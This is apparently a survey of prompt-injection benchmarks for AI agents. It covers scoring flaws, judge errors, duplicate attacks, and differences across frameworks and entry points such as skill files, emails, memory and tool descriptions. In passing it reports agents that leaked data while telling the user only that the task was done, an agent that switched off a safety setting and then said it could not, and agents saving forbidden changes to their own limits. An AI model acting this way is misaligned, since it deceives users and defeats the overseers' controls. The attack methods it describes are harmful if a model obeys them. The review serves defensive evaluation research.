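In 39 of the 43 attack scenarios (91%), the intended attack never reached the agent. The software inserted an attack only if a free-text field describing the data source matched one of four phrases written into the code, and it gave no warning when the field didn't match. In those 39 scenarios, the agent worked with default content that all the scenarios shared, but the software still counted each run as a trial of the intended attack. Shaw concludes that the published results mostly described a single fixed payload, repeated dozens of times.

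The scorer recorded a successful attack whenever the agent called a tool that the attacker also wanted it to call, without checking the arguments. In the vendor example, the legitimate task and the theft both need a database query, so an agent that ignored the comment and confirmed the vendors would count as compromised. Shaw scored the same 258 recorded runs by tool names alone, which gave an attack success rate of 21.7% (56 runs), and again with the arguments checked, which gave 1.2% (3 runs).

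Those runs came from Shaw's corrected software, because the audited benchmark had no saved runs. The 21.7% is therefore the rate the old rule gives on new runs, not a rate the benchmark published. The gap also depends on the toolset. Shaw's agents have only five tools, so the user and the attacker often need the same one.

The benchmark also recorded false rejections, meaning that a defence had blocked legitimate work, when no defence was responsible. All its scenarios shared a few emails and files and one database table, so harmless tasks often referred to files that did not exist. The software counted each resulting "file not found" error as a false rejection, and even agents with no defence had a high false-rejection rate. An earlier report had given the model gemma4:12b a rate of 100% and concluded that it could not use tools, but in Shaw's test it made valid tool calls on all ten simple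 tasks. Another model, qwen2.5-coder:7b, made no valid calls. Shaw calls its security unmeasurable, because an agent that cannot act will not carry out attacks either.

Shaw's replacement only partly fixes this measure. It still gives GPT-5.6-terra a false-rejection rate of 7.7% with no defence installed, which should be impossible by Shaw's own reasoning. It also counts a harmless task as complete if the agent called the required tools, whatever the arguments, so the utility score still uses the shortcut that Shaw removed from the attack score.

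Finally, the benchmark saved only overall percentages, with no record of tool calls, arguments or a defence's decisions. Its reports did not show the other defects, which Shaw found by comparing the source code with the data. The software ran its significance tests on counts it had calculated from rounded percentages.

The most striking correction is for Llama 3.1 8B, whose attack success rate was 62.8% in the audited software and 0 of 43 in Shaw's. The model read the planted text in 41 of the 43 runs, so this time nearly all the attacks reached it. But the old test mostly used a single crude payload, while Shaw's uses subtler instructions that take several steps to carry out. Shaw warns that resisting these does not show that the model would resist cruder ones. Some of the original successes may therefore have been real, and without the old traces nobody can tell how many.

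### Delivered, read, attempted, completed

An attack does harm only if four things happen: the software delivers the payload, the agent reads it, the agent attempts the forbidden action, and the action takes effect. Suppose a team runs the stolen-contract attack from the earlier email example 100 times in each of three set-ups.

| Event | Software loses most of the emails | Model ignores the planted text | Model obeys it, but a filter checks outgoing mail |
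|---|---|---|---|
| The email is in the inbox | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| The assistant opens it | 10 | 95 | 95 |
| The assistant tries to forward the contract | 8 | 4 | 76 |
| The contract reaches the outsider | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Dividing the last row by 100 gives similar success rates, 8%, 4% and 4%, for systems that behave very differently. The assistant in the first column and the one behind the filter each obeyed 80% of the planted emails they read. The filter stopped 72 of 76 attempts, so removing it would let many more attacks succeed. The assistant in the middle column has no filter and little need for one.

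If the software fails to deliver the email containing the attack, the run didn't test the attack and should be dropped. But if the email arrives and the assistant never opens it, the run should count as a failed attack in the overall rate, because the same thing may well happen in real use.

Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, report a test in which no attacks succeeded, but the result doesn't show whether the safeguard works. Their agent framework, Dispach, has a gate that blocks risky actions after the agent has read untrusted content. They tested it with six hostile pages, and all six attacks failed. But the models hadn't attempted any of the six actions, so the gate had nothing to block and the result would have been the same with it switched off.

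Their main experiment does test its safeguard. Dispach lets an agent edit its own configuration, and a check refuses changes to six settings that limit the agent, such as which folders it may write to. Before calling any model, the researchers confirmed that all six settings could be changed without the check. The requests came from ordinary users, not attackers. With no protection, GPT-5.6-luna saved a forbidden change in 25 of 72 cases. With the check in place, two models attempted forbidden changes in 65 of 167 cases and saved none. The researchers point out that the code guarantees this result, but the 65 attempts show that the models did trigger the check.

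A comparison of attempted and completed violations should count both in the same runs. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave Llama 3.1 a simulated bank with a limit on each transfer. On requests that involved some arithmetic, the model attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of cases when the software blocked them, and completed them in 41% of cases in a separate condition that let them through. The paper attributes the gap to enforcement, but something else must explain it, because the software blocked nothing in the runs that produced the 41%.

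Asking the agent what happened would be no better. Shaw found that in the one attack that succeeded against the undefended GPT-5.6-terra, the agent leaked the data and told the user only that the task was done. One of Hossain and Mahmud's agents switched off a safety setting and then told the user that it could not do so.

A fault in the framework may not be visible even in a full transcript. Hossain and Mahmud logged the text that Dispach sent to the models and found that, from the second model call of each turn onward, it placed the user's message after the tool calls made in response to it. The transcripts did not show this reordering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 remarked in 23 of 36 replies that the change had been made before the user asked for it. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 4 of 36, and GPT-5.6-luna never did. A fault that affects some models more than others can easily be mistaken for a difference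 between the models.

### Mistakes by the judge

Many benchmarks use a language model to decide whether an attack worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how the judge's errors change the reported rate. If α is the true success rate, r is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

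reported rate = rα + f(1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other, because r and f are 0.90 and 0.30 on the first system and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. Equal overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that a judge treats two systems alike.

The formula also explains why the tool-name rule distorted the success rate so much in Shaw's data. Only 3 of the 258 attacks had worked, and the rule wrongly flagged 53 of the other 255, so false positives made up nearly all of the reported rate. Missed successes matter more when most attacks succeed. A judge with r = 0.8 and f = 0.05 would overstate a true rate of 2% as 6.5% and understate a true rate of 90% as 72.5%.

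In the human check on MT-AgentRisk described earlier, reviewers agreed with the judge on about 94% of the runs it had marked as completed attacks, so few of these were false positives. The reviewers did not look for successful attacks among the runs marked as refusals or failures, so the check does not measure how many the judge missed.

Even with a perfect judge, an attack's success rate depends on how many tries it gets. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study of chatbots that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. The 89% figure counted a prompt as broken if the best-scoring of 392 responses was judged harmful, while the 31% figure allowed only one response per prompt. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 independent tries. The team also sent unaltered harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at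 a setting that makes its replies highly variable, and 83% of the prompts worked at least once. An attack that gets many attempts should therefore be compared with plain repetition. Jain and colleagues' control experiment is a good example of this comparison, and its 15 unconnected attempts per contest never succeeded.

### One attack counted many times

Collections of attacks contain a lot of repetition. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, pooled 868,374 records and removed 48.8% of them as exact duplicates. It compared records byte for byte, so it kept copies that differed by a single capital letter. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) analyses a public game in which players made 415,644 prompt-injection attacks on one another. Apart from differences in capitals and spacing, these attacks contained 271,378 distinct texts, which fell into 121,226 families of closely related wording.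 Even in AdvBench, a widely used set of only 520 harmful requests, *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of the items were near-identical at a similarity threshold of 0.95.

Duplicates make a test set smaller than it looks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks models on their resistance to jailbreaks, estimates the effective number of attacks as

N_eff = (Σw)² / (wᵀRw)

Here w lists the weight of each attack, and R gives the similarity of every pair, from 0 for attacks that share no distinguishing technique to 1 for attacks with the same techniques. Suppose 100 equally weighted attacks consist of ten copies each of ten unrelated techniques. The numerator is 100² = 10,000 and the denominator is 10 × 10² = 1,000, so N_eff is 10. At a measured success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±10 points for 100 independent attacks and about ±31 points for ten.

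The formula gives an even smaller number for the benchmark that Shaw audited. If the 39 scenarios with default content count as copies of one attack and the other four as unrelated, N_eff is 43² / (39² + 4), or about 1.2. The user's tasks varied, so the runs were not identical, but the suite was little better than a single example as a sample of attacks. Hossain and Mahmud make a similar correction to their own results. They ran six requests of each type six times each, and say the effective sample is closer to 6 than to 36.

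Repetition can raise or lower an attack success rate. Suppose one of ten techniques works against an agent. A test set with equal numbers of each gives a success rate of 10%. If 91 of 100 items use the technique that works, the rate is 91%, and if only one does, it is 1%. Dingeto and Leeney think existing benchmarks understate the danger, partly because most replay the same payload in every run.

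Developers also use collections of successful attacks to train agents to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a larger collection can produce a weaker defence, a finding Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. The researchers ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. The researchers then trained the model on each collection by reinforcement learning and tested it with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 AgentDojo cases. The most successful attack hijacked the PISmith-trained model in 47.5% of cases and the RL-Hammer-trained model in 27.5%.

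He and colleagues suspected that PISmith kept finding the same few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. To measure this, they have a language model describe how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They turn the descriptions into vectors, the columns of a matrix X, and look for a small dictionary D of basic strategies that can rebuild them:

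minimise ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second pushes most of the weights in Γ to zero, so that each description uses only a few strategies. Its constant α is unrelated to the success rate above. For a new attack, the method finds the dictionary strategies that best rebuild its description, and a grading model rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain it. The Explainability Score is this rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An attack that only rewords old ones should score near 1, and one with a new strategy near 0.

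If an attacker keeps discovering new strategies, its growing dictionary should explain more and more of an unfamiliar set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score on this measure levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine stages. The team's own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, reached about 0.60. It earns an extra reward for successful attacks that its current dictionary cannot explain. The comparison therefore favours it, since its training optimises the same kind of score. The grading model has not been checked against human judgements.

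Each collection's effect on training is a more independent test. For each collection used in training, the table shows how many of the 40 cases the most successful unfamiliar attack then hijacked. Supervised training here means copying recorded examples of correct behaviour.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
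| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection gave the worse defence in three rows out of four, but two of those differences are only one or two cases. On Llama the two collections were nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks, so those rows provide little evidence on whether a bigger collection hurts. The main result therefore rests mostly on the first row. PIPETTE-Red's advantage is more consistent, but it also collected the most attacks on both models, and the experiment does not separate variety from quantity. He et al. acknowledge that low variety may not be the only cause. The results are good evidence that the number of successful attacks poorly predicts their value for training, but weaker evidence that repetition is the reason.

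### How far the corrections reach

Shaw audited only one benchmark and left to future work the question of how common the four defects are elsewhere. The tool-name error should not affect AgentDojo or ToolHazard-Bench, which mainly check the final state of the data, but payloads could still go undelivered in either. A broader audit, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), found exploitable scoring flaws in all ten agent benchmarks it examined. Those benchmarks measure general ability, so the result makes scoring errors in security benchmarks more plausible but does not show that they exist.

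Comparisons within one benchmark are more reliable than its absolute rates. If the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, then by the formula above the reported difference is (r − f) times the true one. It is smaller than the true difference but has the same sign, as long as the judge is better than chance. MT-AgentRisk's 16-point increase from single messages to several turns would then be an underestimate. The error rates could differ, however, if, for example, the judge makes more mistakes on longer traces.

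Stricter scoring can also miss real attacks. A rule that counts only emails to a particular address will miss an agent that writes the same bank details to a public file. Audit software can also contain errors. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) documents errors in its own checks of five safety benchmarks for language models, none of which were visible in the reported numbers. Other researchers would need Shaw's traces to look for similar problems. Shaw has released the test software and analysis scripts, but is withholding the full attack suites and the results for individual scenarios until the final version of the paper is public.

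## Attack success when only the framework, the tools or the point of attack changes

Several experiments keep the model the same but change something else, such as the agent framework or where the attacker's instruction appears. They test whether an attack success rate from one set-up is a good guide to the rate in another. In the earlier example, the office might move its assistant to another framework, or the stranger might put the same instruction in a tool's description instead of an email. Few of the experiments change only one thing, because a framework usually brings its own standing instructions, tools and way of passing on results.

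### One model on several frameworks

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that run on a user's own computer and can read files, handle email and execute code. In each of its 120 cases, an honest user sends 64 messages, of which the first 45 are ordinary work. Around turns 46 to 48, the agent reads fixed text that the attacker has injected into a skill file (instructions that the agent treats as operating procedures), an email from a seemingly trusted colleague, or a web page. The user then asks for reports, email drafts and checklists, in which the agent might include passwords or a fraudulent account number.

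The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three frameworks. OpenClaw is a popular open-source assistant, Nanobot is a lighter alternative with similar tools, and NemoClaw is NVIDIA's sandboxed version of OpenClaw. The table gives attack success rates in percent for each entry point, the place where the attacker's text reaches the agent.

| Framework | Skill file | Email | Web page | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
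| OpenClaw | 55.0 | 45.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Nanobot | 50.0 | 62.5 | 33.3 | 48.6 |
| NemoClaw | 58.3 | 58.3 | 20.8 | 45.8 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the model and framework together, because attacks succeeded more often overall on Nanobot than on OpenClaw, and the most dangerous entry point was email on Nanobot but skill files on OpenClaw. Both differences rest on few cases, and the paper reports no significance test. The benchmark has 40 cases per entry point, but some reported rates, such as 33.3% and 58.3%, are impossible with 40 cases, while every rate for Nanobot and NemoClaw is possible with 24. If Nanobot was tested on 24 cases per entry point, email attacks succeeded 15 times and skill attacks 12 times, compared with 18 and 22 times out of 40 on OpenClaw. The 95% interval around the overall increase of 8.6 percentage points would then run from about −6 to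 +23, which is consistent with a moderate framework effect or none.

Each framework also kept its default prompt and tool configuration, so the comparison suits an office choosing between finished products but doesn't show whether the loop, the prompt or the tools caused a difference. NemoClaw restricts network and file access, yet attacks succeeded against it at least as often as against OpenClaw, which suggests a limit of sandboxing. The likely reason is that many of the attacks succeed when the agent writes a secret into a document the user asked for.

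Changing the model made a bigger difference. On OpenClaw, the attack success rate ranged from 40.0% for Sonnet 4.6 to 75.0% for GPT-5.1. Wei and colleagues say their framework comparison extends David Gringras's *Safety under scaffolding* (2026), which found that the framework changes measured safety. They say their contribution is to measure harmful actions, whereas Gringras used indirect indicators of safety.

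*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group from MT-AgentRisk, compares more models. Its 496 tasks cover malicious users, planted content, poisoned skills, contaminated memory, and situations in which an agent can do harm without any attacker. The agents use working tools in isolated containers. Claude Opus 4.6 grades each trace on up to three scales: whether the agent avoided harm (outcome), recognised the attack (awareness) and completed the user's legitimate task (usefulness).

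Outcome and awareness scores can differ widely. On OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 95 out of 100 for outcome on all three indirect injection templates, but below 25 for awareness. Li and colleagues expect such agents to fail against new variants because, in their view, the agents avoid harm without noticing the attack. That is plausible, but a low awareness score could also mean that the agent ignored the planted text and didn't mention it.

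For the framework comparison, the team ran eight open-weight models on OpenClaw, Hermes and NanoClaw, with the same tasks and judge. They reported a weighted score instead of an attack success rate. For most tasks it is

score = 0.6 × outcome + 0.2 × awareness + 0.2 × usefulness

A malicious user's direct request includes no legitimate task, so the weights for such requests are 0.7 for outcome and 0.3 for awareness. Higher scores are better.

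| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | NanoClaw | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.0 | 43.8 | 55.4 | 15.2 |
| GLM-5 | 62.3 | 71.7 | 67.3 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 54.2 | 51.6 | 58.6 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 51.4 | 47.3 | 47.8 | 4.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 40.4 | 41.7 | 38.0 | 3.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.2 | 51.2 | 52.4 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 45.5 | 45.2 | 47.5 | 2.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 1.5 |

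No framework is generally safer than the others. The averages are 51.8 for OpenClaw, 50.4 for Hermes and 52.3 for NanoClaw, and Hermes is the worst framework for DeepSeek-V4-Pro but the best for GLM-5. Many of the smaller differences could be chance. Li and colleagues ran several parts of the benchmark four times with GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.5. Based on those runs, and if the parts vary independently, the scores in the table would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points for GLM-5 and 2.5 for MiniMax-M2.5. Chance could therefore explain the ranges for the last five models, but probably not those for GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

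Whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro does more harm on Hermes is less clear. After reading transcripts, the researchers attributed part of its lower score to Hermes's stricter tool permissions, which made exploratory tool calls fail and left more runs incomplete. But judging by the model's scores on OpenClaw, even a fall in usefulness to zero would account for only about 7 points of the 15-point difference. The rest must come from the outcome and awareness scores, which the paper doesn't break down by framework.

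This comparison also left out the benchmark's evolving attacks, in which a model rewrites a malicious request after seeing how the agent responded. The team tested these only on OpenClaw. Across 46 direct requests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate of unsafe outcomes rose from 23.9% to 50.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 32.6% to 19.6%. Apart from chance variation, an attacker that kept its best attempt should do at least as well as with the original request, so these figures probably cover only the rewritten requests. They don't show whether an attacker could adapt to the weaknesses of a particular framework.

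*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of different defaults by giving each agent the same standing instructions, tools and user request on LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara. (Most of the team work at Vectara, which sells the third framework.) However, the benchmark mostly measures ordinary mistakes. In 398 of its 580 scenarios, every tool works normally. The other 182 alter a tool's response in one of five ways: too much data, missing data, an error, several possible matches, or a planted instruction. The paper gives no count or separate score for planted instructions. If the five types were equally common, about 36 scenarios (6%) would contain one. An agent can also fail one of these without obeying the attacker, because passing requires both the expected tool calls and a correct answer.

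Naik and colleagues conclude that the framework has little effect, with each model's overall score varying by at most 2 to 3 points. In their results, however, DeepSeek-V3.2's score differed by 3.7 points between LangChain (66.7) and Vectara (63.0). Scores within a single domain sometimes varied more. On email tasks, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 86.0 on LlamaIndex and 69.0 on LangChain. The results are good evidence that average competence changes little across these three frameworks when prompts and tools match, but they can't show the same for resistance to attacks. The researchers also had to extract tool calls differently on each framework, which would affect a trace detector too.

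### Frameworks that coordinate several agents

In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) built the same university information system in two frameworks, AutoGen and CrewAI. An orchestrator receives each request and brings in specialist agents for tasks such as course registration or managing student accounts. In AutoGen, one agent hands control of the conversation to another, whereas in CrewAI the orchestrator assigns subtasks and collects the results.

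The researchers tried 13 attacks on each of five models, giving 65 tests per framework. The AutoGen version rejected 34 attacks (52.3%) and the CrewAI version rejected 20 (30.8%). When the same model faced the same attack on both frameworks, the results differed in 14 of the 65 pairs, and in all 14 the attack succeeded only on CrewAI. Such a one-sided split is unlikely to be chance, but ten of the 14 pairs came from two models, Grok 2 and Nova Pro. For the other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, the results differed in only 4 of 39 pairs. The framework can also affect which model looks safest. Grok 2 tied for the most rejections on AutoGen, with 8 of 13, but had the fewest on CrewAI, with 2.

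The scoring makes the size of the gap uncertain. Seven of the 13 attacks only try to extract the system's internal details, such as agents' names, instructions and tools. Nguyen and Husain describe another as a baseline request for legitimate student data, yet they count it as an attack. When they asked Grok 2 on CrewAI to search files for secrets, it made one up, which they also counted as a success. All five models are old by current standards, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about today's agents.

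*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw in twelve experiments, all using the small model GPT-4o mini. Six had the same main outcome on all four frameworks. For example, every agent read a secret file when the attacker asked for a chain of individually permitted tool calls, and every framework blocked a crafted file path that led outside the agent's folder.

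Some of the differences in the other six are hard to interpret. In the prompt injection experiments, the agents on LangChain, LangGraph and OpenClaw opened a secret file when a request presented it as necessary for a complete summary. The AutoGen agent didn't open it, and none of the four revealed the secret in its answer. The paper gives one outcome per framework for each version of the attack, so it doesn't show how often AutoGen would resist. In another experiment, which used encoded instructions to create a file, the attack on LangChain only partially succeeded because a decoding error, rather than a security feature, changed the filename.

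The largest differences appeared when the researchers inserted false claims into a conversation's history. Agents repeated the claims in 66.9% of responses on OpenClaw, 78.0% on LangChain, 92.6% on LangGraph and 92.8% on AutoGen, averaged over three repetitions. LangChain passed the messages straight to the model, while the other three had a second stage that reviewed a draft answer. The extra stage evidently didn't protect LangGraph or AutoGen. OpenClaw's lower rate may reflect less use of the conversation history in general rather than better judgement. Its accuracy with unpoisoned conversations was only 61.3%, compared with 87.5% to 90.7% for the others.

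In a related experiment, the false claims were in a long-term memory store, and every framework used the same search system. The success rates varied much less, from 45.1% on OpenClaw to 49.3% on LangGraph. Lazer and colleagues decline to rank the frameworks, because their results describe particular configurations that include code written for the experiments. AutoGen's mixed results support their caution. Its agent was the only one that left the secret file unopened, but false claims in a conversation succeeded most often on AutoGen.

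### The same attack in a different place

On OpenClaw, all five models in ClawSafety were most vulnerable to attacks through skill files and least vulnerable to attacks through web pages. In AgentCanary, the average rate of unsafe outcomes across twelve models on OpenClaw was 9% for indirect injection, 42% for contaminated memory and 62% for poisoned skills with the harmful part hidden in scripts. But each entry point has its own attack texts and goals, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the entry point. Wei and colleagues tried 23 designs for web attacks before finding an approach that worked, so the web results depend partly on how good their final design was.

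Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, avoided this problem by using exactly the same text in two places. They added an attacker-controlled tool to AgentDojo and planted the instruction either at the end of the tool's output or at the end of its description, which the model receives before choosing any tools. The user's task, the attacker's goal, the other tools, the framework and the success check stayed the same. They tested 13 models on all four AgentDojo suites.

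Some models reacted in opposite ways. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the attack in 8.8% of cases when the text was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. The rates for GPT-4.1 were 54.9% and 6.8%. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order between the two conditions, with a 95% interval of 39.7% to 52.6%. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half of all pairs, so a model's rank on one entry point is a very poor predictor of its rank on the other. The share of reversed pairs ranged from 38.5% in the travel suite to 57.7% in the office suite.

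A reversal counts equally whether the models differ by one point or fifty, so the rankings make the problem look more uniform than it is. Sakib and colleagues also found that testing tool outputs alone underestimates a model's higher attack success rate by 9.1 points on average, but the median is only 1.4. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 account for about 80% of the total. For most of the other models, testing outputs alone gives roughly the right level of risk, although it may rank them in the wrong order.

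A model's weaker entry point was fairly stable across tasks. The entry point that was weaker on three suites was also weaker on the fourth in 40 of 52 cases (76.9%). Attacks through the entry point chosen this way succeeded in 44.0% of cases, compared with 37.5% for attacks through tool outputs alone and 46.5% for attacks through whichever entry point worked better in each case. This is encouraging for applying results to new tasks, but all four suites belong to AgentDojo, so it doesn't show that the same weakness would appear on another framework.

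The agent always receives the tool's description, but it sees the output only if it calls the attacker's tool. Some of the difference for Gemini 3 Flash could therefore come from seeing descriptions more often rather than trusting them more. This can't explain the results for GPT-4.1, which was much more vulnerable to attacks in the output.

How well defences worked also depended on the entry point. Repeating the user's request and marking untrusted text both substantially reduced attacks through tool outputs, but left much more risk from tool descriptions. A filter that considered the descriptions when selecting tools suppressed both kinds of attack. A text detector that screens only tool outputs would miss an instruction planted in a tool description.

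AgentCanary tests two narrower changes in the point of attack, both on OpenClaw. In the first, Li and colleagues took poisoned skills and moved the harmful actions from each skill's readable description into the scripts it runs. Unsafe outcomes rose from 15.7% to 74.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 2.0% to 15.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 51 of the benchmark's 110 skills. The harmful behaviour was the same in both versions, so testing only the version with harmful actions in the description would have greatly overestimated Sonnet 4.5's safety.

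The other change was to remove the ordinary content around a planted instruction, so that the instruction stood alone, as if the attacker controlled the whole page. With the most effective of three templates, GLM-5's rate of unsafe outcomes over 181 tasks was 9.4% with the ordinary content and 23.2% without it. For GPT-5.4 the rates were 0.0% and 6.1%. Removing the content also left the agent with no real information to complete the user's task, so the higher rates could reflect either a more prominent instruction or the lack of anything else to do.

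### Possible explanations

Nguyen and Husain suggest that AutoGen's specialists reject more attacks than CrewAI's because they receive the complete history, including the user's original words. CrewAI's orchestrator may summarise a request and remove signs of an attack. Nguyen and Husain also suggest that AutoGen's explicit handoffs give the model more chances to refuse, and that CrewAI's specialists trust whatever the orchestrator assigns. They didn't test these explanations separately, which would require, for example, running one framework with full histories and again with summaries. In other cases, a full history might help an attacker, because a planted instruction stays in it.

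Wei and colleagues tested the effect of conversation length on eight finance cases. The attack success rate rose from 50.0% with 10 turns to 77.5% with 64 against Sonnet 4.6, and from 75.0% to 95.0% against GPT-5.1. They think longer conversations make the agent more familiar with the office's routines and so more willing to follow instructions in trusted sources. But a longer conversation also gives the agent more chances to leak something. In the 64-turn version, the user asks for documents in 16 turns, which is more turns than the short version has in total. It is also unclear what the percentages measure, since 77.5% can't be a share of eight cases or of 24 runs, at three per case.

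There is better evidence that agents trust some sources more than others. In eight of the ClawSafety cases, Wei and colleagues replaced coworkers' names with job titles throughout the workspace but left the attacks unchanged. Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 planted secrets with the names present and 19 without them. The researchers infer that the agent had been checking whether an email's sender matched a known coworker. Some smaller comparisons point in a similar direction. Sonnet 4.6 ran a malicious script that replaced a familiar file, but inspected and refused a similar script in a new file. It also resisted two web alerts that told it to update a record, but accepted one that only stated that two values didn't match. These smaller comparisons cover too few cases to support general rules, but they suggest ideas for further tests.

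Sakib and colleagues' experiment shows that the effect of a source depends on the model, but it doesn't show why. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 may have learned during training to give tool descriptions different levels of authority, or they may differ in how they process text at different positions in the prompt.

Permission checks have the most direct support, because Lazer and colleagues tested configurations with and without them. In one experiment, an attacker's instruction in a project summary asked a second agent to read a protected file. The agent disclosed the secret on all four frameworks when nothing checked who had authorised the request, and on none when the check was added. A similar pair of configurations for forged approvals gave the same result. The design partly explains these results, since the protected version also removed the attacker's request or the tool needed to carry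 it out. In a separate experiment with shell commands, the LangChain agent accepted the attacker's instructions, and only an approval step stopped them from running. Much of this protection was application code that the researchers added, so an office that switched frameworks would have to build and test it again.

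## Proposals for a common test procedure

If two companies test their office assistants against planted emails and report attack success rates of 5% and 40%, the assistant with the higher rate could still be the safer one. To compare them, a buyer would need to know each assistant's model and framework versions, since a framework can change the result for some models. The buyer would also need to know which tools each assistant had, because an assistant can't forward a contract without a tool for sending mail. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that each benchmark standardise what agents are and aren't allowed to do, which would make results easier to compare.

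The companies would also have to agree on how many turns the attacker gets in each conversation and how many separate attempts. Allowing more attempts raises the success rate if one success is enough, whereas averaging over more repeats only makes the rate more precise. In an experiment in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, attacks with five different goals on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 would almost always have been enough, so some attacks must have had little chance of success however often CAISI tried them.

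Finally, the companies would need to use the same scoring rule and the same set of harmless tasks. Without harmless tasks, an assistant that refuses every request gets a perfect security score.

### The Internet-Draft

*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test procedure to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Han, Chen and their two colleagues all work at China Mobile. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, which the IETF says should be cited only as "work in progress". It is intended for Informational status, so it would not become a standard even if the IETF published it. Version 00 is dated 5 July 2026 and expires on 6 January 2027. No later version had appeared by late August.

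The draft covers the whole agent, including its model, memory, planning software, tools and infrastructure. Testers may use only inputs that they can control and reproduce. There are 55 metrics in four groups, and each is a pass rate:

metric value = test cases passed / all test cases

A test case that times out counts as a failure, so a slow server can lower a security score. Testers multiply each value by 100, take a weighted average within each group, and then take a weighted average of the four group averages. They can adjust both sets of weights to suit the agent and the business. A total of 80 or more means low risk. If the total is below 60, the operator has to take the agent offline.

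The test for multi-round attacks is a five-round dialogue that gradually leads the agent towards revealing a password or breaking a rule. The draft doesn't specify whether the attacker follows a script or reacts to the replies. For tool-call chains, the tester alters one tool's output and checks whether later tools act on it. This threat differs from *STAC*'s chains of harmless-looking calls. For indirect injection, the agent reads web pages with instructions hidden in comments or transparent text. To measure delayed attacks, the tester plants an instruction in memory in one session and tries to trigger it in the next.

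Han and colleagues also recommend attacks that evolve during the test, but they don't specify a limit on the attacker's attempts, a number of repeats, or a set of harmless tasks.

They applied the procedure to two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, using 16 metrics for OpenClaw and 38 for Hermes, with slightly different weights. The results show how a flexible procedure makes comparison difficult. The last two columns of the table give the scores recalculated with only the 12 metrics used for both agents.

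| Group | OpenClaw, published | Hermes, published | OpenClaw, shared metrics | Hermes, shared metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 25.0 | 28.6 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Interaction | 26.7 | 7.4 | 26.7 | 0.0 |
| Operation | 0.0 | 96.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Infrastructure | 9.5 | 91.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Weighted total | 15.5 | 57.3 | 7.2 | 63.5 |

Changing only the metrics moves Hermes across the 60-point line. The totals also don't show the scores on indirect injection, which matter most for planted emails. Hermes scored 0 and OpenClaw scored 66.7, even though Hermes has by far the higher total.

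Even some of the shared metrics used different tests. For "hallucination mitigation", OpenClaw had to handle download tasks with false premises, while Hermes faced injections disguised by encoding. OpenClaw also ran on two models, and it scored 0 on both model metrics because the local model failed, although the commercial one had passed. Most scores are 0, 66.7 or 100, which would fit three test cases per metric. With three cases, a score of 0 is compatible with a true pass rate as high as about 71%.

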